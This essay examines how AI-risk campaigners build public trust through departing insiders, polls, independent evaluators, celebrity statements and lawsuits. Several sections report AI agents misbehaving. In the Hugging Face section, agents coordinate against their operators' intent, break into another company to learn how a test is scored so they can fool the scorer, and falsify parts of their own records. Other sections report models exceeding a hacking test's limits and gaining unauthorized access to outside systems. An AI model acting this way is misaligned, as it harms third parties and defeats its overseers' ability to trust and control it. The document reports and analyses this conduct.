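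Some politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause development, and argued that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Sanders evidently thought the insiders' testimony would persuade people, though he had already called for AI regulation before they spoke.

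Surveys can't isolate the effect of any departure. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. This suggests that the many resignations in between didn't strongly persuade people of all political views, though something else may have reassured conservatives, and liberals may have become more worried for other reasons.

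Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon resigned, found that 73% of people were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. In the earlier poll Jain reported, from late May and early June, only 27% of voters thought extinction likely. A person can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, so the difference does not show a surge in belief. Amodei's essay, Trump's "hoax" posts and the Hugging Face attack also came between the two polls.

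Researchers could test how resignations affect trust by giving people the same warning from a current employee, from someone who quit after collecting their shares, or from someone who quit and gave them up. They could test funding rules by varying whether an evaluator takes company money. Funding rules may have little effect on the general public's trust, because few people are likely to know which nonprofits refuse donations from AI company employees. Legislators and journalists are more likely to ask who paid for a report and to pass their judgment on to others.

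## Making the case without asking the public to trust the companies

Listeners still have to trust a researcher who resigns from an AI company, or an evaluator that refuses its money. Safety researchers and campaigners have also looked for arguments that require less trust. Some cite incidents and test records that outsiders can check. Others recruit speakers from outside the industry, or quote the companies' own warnings against them.

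### The attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the public didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without naming a culprit, and OpenAI published its own account later. A company that has just been breached has little reason to exaggerate the attack. Each company could also correct its own version afterward. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face clarified in late July that the agent had not hacked the cloud company Modal.

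OpenAI then let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, work at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could fool the scorer.

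These findings support one step in the argument for catastrophic risk, the claim that AI systems may pursue goals nobody intended and work around the controls people put on them. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. The findings are much weaker evidence about extinction. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, so a skeptic can accept every fact in their report and still think a catastrophe is unlikely. Engagious still found in its dial tests that the story can persuade people.

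OpenAI had a lot of control over the investigation. According to Fortune, it asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13. But OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its own systems after July 13. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, which didn't cover how the behavior arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. They also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and the investigators changed some of their emphasis and tone after its comments. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits.

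Wijk and colleagues checked some of what OpenAI gave them by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board, but that because of gaps in the transcripts they had only a little over 90% of it. The agents had also learned to falsify parts of their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsifications they found were small tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler cases. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They never caught it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

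Some readers objected to calling such an investigation independent. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the attack less alarming. A company that can choose the dates, the questions and the redactions will probably use that power to hide embarrassing facts, and the most embarrassing ones here would be further failures to control its agents. People who distrust OpenAI therefore have more reason to think the full story is worse than to think it is better.

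Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that investigators should aim to let outside scientists read the evidence and reach their own conclusions. Those scientists will usually still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgment. Publishing the evidence also helps outsiders tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra, who was one of the three investigators, concedes that the team did not publish its code or the instructions it gave to its AI assistants. Few members of the public will read a 91-page analysis. Most will rely on a journalist or scientist who has read it, but they can choose one who has never worked with an AI company.

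### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An evaluator can also examine a company's argument that its models are safe. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report that raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends on several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and are very unlikely to be severely misaligned without the company having noticed.

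METR's reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

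The difference matters because models are improving quickly. If the risk is low because Anthropic has made its models trustworthy, it may stay low as they become more capable, but if it is low because the models are weak, that reassurance will not last.

The review is also hard to explain as an attempt to flatter Anthropic, because it didn't endorse the company's reasoning, or to frighten the public, because it didn't reject the company's conclusion. But METR could not have written it without Anthropic's help. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. In May, METR (2026) had published a harsher review of an earlier Anthropic report, saying that the section on automated research did not adequately support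 the conclusion. Anthropic evidently tolerates some criticism, though readers can't know how much.

Anthropic has since given up its veto. From October 15, six METR staff members had nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, according to an article on a Japanese news site, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). METR published its first results from this arrangement on November 5. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

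The extra access made METR better informed but did not make its evidence easier to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Beyond that, readers have to trust METR's judgment, which is what Cotra hoped to avoid.

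Governments can produce their own records of how AI models behave. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in 9 of 43 attempts. These actions affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. Skeptics can object that these conditions invited trouble, but because a government body reported the result, they can't say a company invented it to impress customers.

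The prospect of outside scrutiny can also make a company search its own records more thoroughly. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

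A company can report an incident accurately and still play down what it means. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' hacking was best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, and later retreated from that claim. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The letter made the incidents sound less frightening, which fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic exaggerates danger to sell its products.

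The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. As long as companies decide whom to admit and what to redact, they can shut out an evaluator who embarrasses them. A law requiring access would solve this problem, but campaigners would first have to persuade legislators with the evidence that companies choose to share.

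### Speakers from outside the industry

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, retired admiral Mike Mullen, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

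Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the 2025 statement, although all three had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The earlier one was much easier for them to support because it named a danger and a priority but required no action. In a July 2023 YouGov poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% of voters agreed with its wording. The 2025 statement calls for a ban on something the leading companies are openly trying to build, so it is hard to dismiss as an advertisement for them or as a plan to shut out their smaller rivals.

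The range of signatories should also make coordination seem less plausible. A listener might suspect one donor of directing ten AI researchers, but would struggle to name a donor who could direct both Bannon and Rice. Bannon may also reach conservatives who would ignore a professor, just as Republican leaders were among the most effective messengers in Bolsen's climate experiment.

But Prince Harry and Bannon are not experts on whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Most of the public figures who signed were probably relying on what a few researchers had told them, so their signatures add little evidence that the danger is real. The signatures are better evidence that people with very different politics can agree on what to do about it. Celebrities can also hurt the campaign, because a hostile news channel could make Harry the face of it, much as Fox made Gore the face of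 climate change.

Asking for a specific policy can also make some experts unwilling to sign a statement. Some AI safety researchers refused to sign another statement in favor of a ban even though they broadly agreed with it. Some objected to an ambiguous term or to the lack of a clear way to lift the ban, and others said they were happy to state facts but not to endorse a policy. A sentence simple enough for the public to remember will leave out qualifications that many researchers consider important.

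The *International AI Safety Report* gives experts a much larger role. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio chairs it and assembled a team of writers, most of them academics. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, nominated people to an advisory panel. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that commented on drafts of the first full edition, published in January 2025. Companies could point out technical mistakes this way, but the writers had the final say over the content.

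The report summarizes existing research and does not recommend policies. It describes disagreements among experts, and its senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of AI catastrophe. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that it doesn't just repeat one group's opinion, even though a critic could object that Bengio, who is very worried about AI, had too much influence over the choice of writers.

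This summary of published research will miss whatever AI companies don't publish, and those companies produce much of the research on the most advanced models. It is also long and technical, so it mostly reaches the public through journalists and officials.

How much a campaign needs experts depends on what its audience doubts. A voter who thinks AI safety is a project of Silicon Valley liberals might listen to Bannon. A legislator who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is needs the report, and a longer list of celebrities won't help. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the names on the 2025 statement made anyone more worried about AI or more willing to support a ban.

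### Campaigns and lawsuits against the companies

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and treat the companies as part of the danger. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* argues that company heads' dishonesty is a strange reason to conclude that AI must be safe, because the companies routinely play down the danger. It also lists worried people who have no stake in AI companies, including the late Pope and Lina Khan. In 2023, when Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 15%. She is not an ally of large technology companies, though her figure was an offhand guess.

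Some campaign groups attack particular companies for breaking their promises. PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international pause on training the most powerful models. In June 2025 its supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing the safety information it had promised. Anyone can check whether a company published a document on time, and people can be angry about a broken promise without having an opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction.

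ControlAI uses the companies' warnings more directly. In its campaign statement for British politicians, it first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, then asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 members of the UK Parliament had backed the campaign by December 2025, so citing the company heads doesn't put every politician off. But politicians who were already worried were more likely to sign, and ControlAI did not compare this statement with one that left the company heads out.

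On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. They also cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

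Courts usually exclude statements made outside the courtroom when someone offers them as proof of what they assert, because the other side can't question the speaker under oath. American courts make an exception when one party uses its opponent's own words against it, since the opponent doesn't need a chance to question itself. A judge or jury may consider the statement but doesn't have to believe it.

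An admission can be useful even if nobody trusts the speaker. Suppose the head of a company has said that its AI could kill everyone. Either he meant it, and the company knew of a grave danger and went on building, or he didn't, and he misled the public about his own product. The company has something to answer for in both cases, so its critics only have to prove that he said it.

The accusation that the company head was lying is a strong argument about the company's conduct but a much weaker one about AI. A listener who believes it may worry less about the risk, so campaigners who want people to take that risk seriously do better to accuse the company head of recklessness.

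A company's admissions of its own mistakes don't have this weakness. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI knows better than anyone what its staff saw, and it gains nothing by saying they reacted late.

Using warnings as evidence in court could also discourage companies from giving them. Lovely believed that lawyers had already pushed company heads toward optimism. If the nonprofits win because Altman and Amodei spoke about the danger, other executives will learn to keep quiet, as tobacco executives did for decades. The public would then know less about what the people closest to the technology fear, unless the law also required companies to disclose those fears.

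### The Harvard event

The survey at Harvard on March 11, 2026 is one of the few attempts to measure how an audience reacts to Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin co-wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

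The rise in the median estimate of the risk, from 50% to 70%, makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the middle answer moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose before and after answers could be matched, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Nine of the 15 newcomers (60%) became more worried.

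Self-selection limits the result even more. Before the talk, attendees were already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. About 180 people came, and half of them are missing from the matched results. Those who left early or ignored the second survey may have been the least impressed. Most importantly, people who think AI risk is a sales pitch probably would not have come.

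The event also can't show whether criticism of the companies helped, because everyone heard the same talk.

### Could attacks on the companies hurt safety researchers?

The "truth" campaign could call tobacco companies liars without discrediting the doctors who warned about smoking, because few people thought the doctors worked for those companies. But many AI safety researchers have worked at AI companies, have friends there or depend on them for access to models, so an attack on the companies can easily discredit the researchers too.

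A September 2026 post on X shows how far distrust of one company can spread. Bass (2026) began with the accusation that Anthropic wanted regulatory capture, then claimed that METR depended financially on the company's success because a foundation that holds Anthropic stock funds the groups that support METR. He extended the charge to a journalism nonprofit and to Coxon, and concluded that none of these groups could be trusted to assess AI. He offered no proof that anyone had changed a finding to please Anthropic, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But his readers could come away distrusting almost everyone who warns about AI without having considered any argument about whether AI is dangerous.

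Gyges (2026) makes a more careful case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has no power over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. This criticism makes most sense to someone who thinks AI companies need a stricter supervisor than METR, and a reader can accept it without thinking AI is safe.

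Distrust of evaluators can therefore lead people either to dismiss the risk or to demand stronger oversight. Campaigners can encourage demands for oversight by accusing companies of specific failures, such as a late safety report or a badly secured test. If they say that contact with an AI company corrupts everyone, they make dismissal more likely. That claim would also discredit some of their best evidence, because the investigators who described the Hugging Face attack had worked in OpenAI's offices, using its data and computing credits.

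In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if companies the size of Anthropic didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. But a large company can survive such criticism more easily than a small nonprofit whose influence depends on its reputation for independence.

Nobody appears to have tested whether criticism of AI companies lowers trust in independent researchers. An experimenter could show some people an attack on OpenAI's conduct, show others an attack on everyone who works with AI companies, and then give both groups the same warning from a university scientist. If only the broader attack made the scientist less believable, campaigners could criticize the companies harshly without undermining independent researchers, as long as they didn't extend the criticism to everyone who works with the companies.
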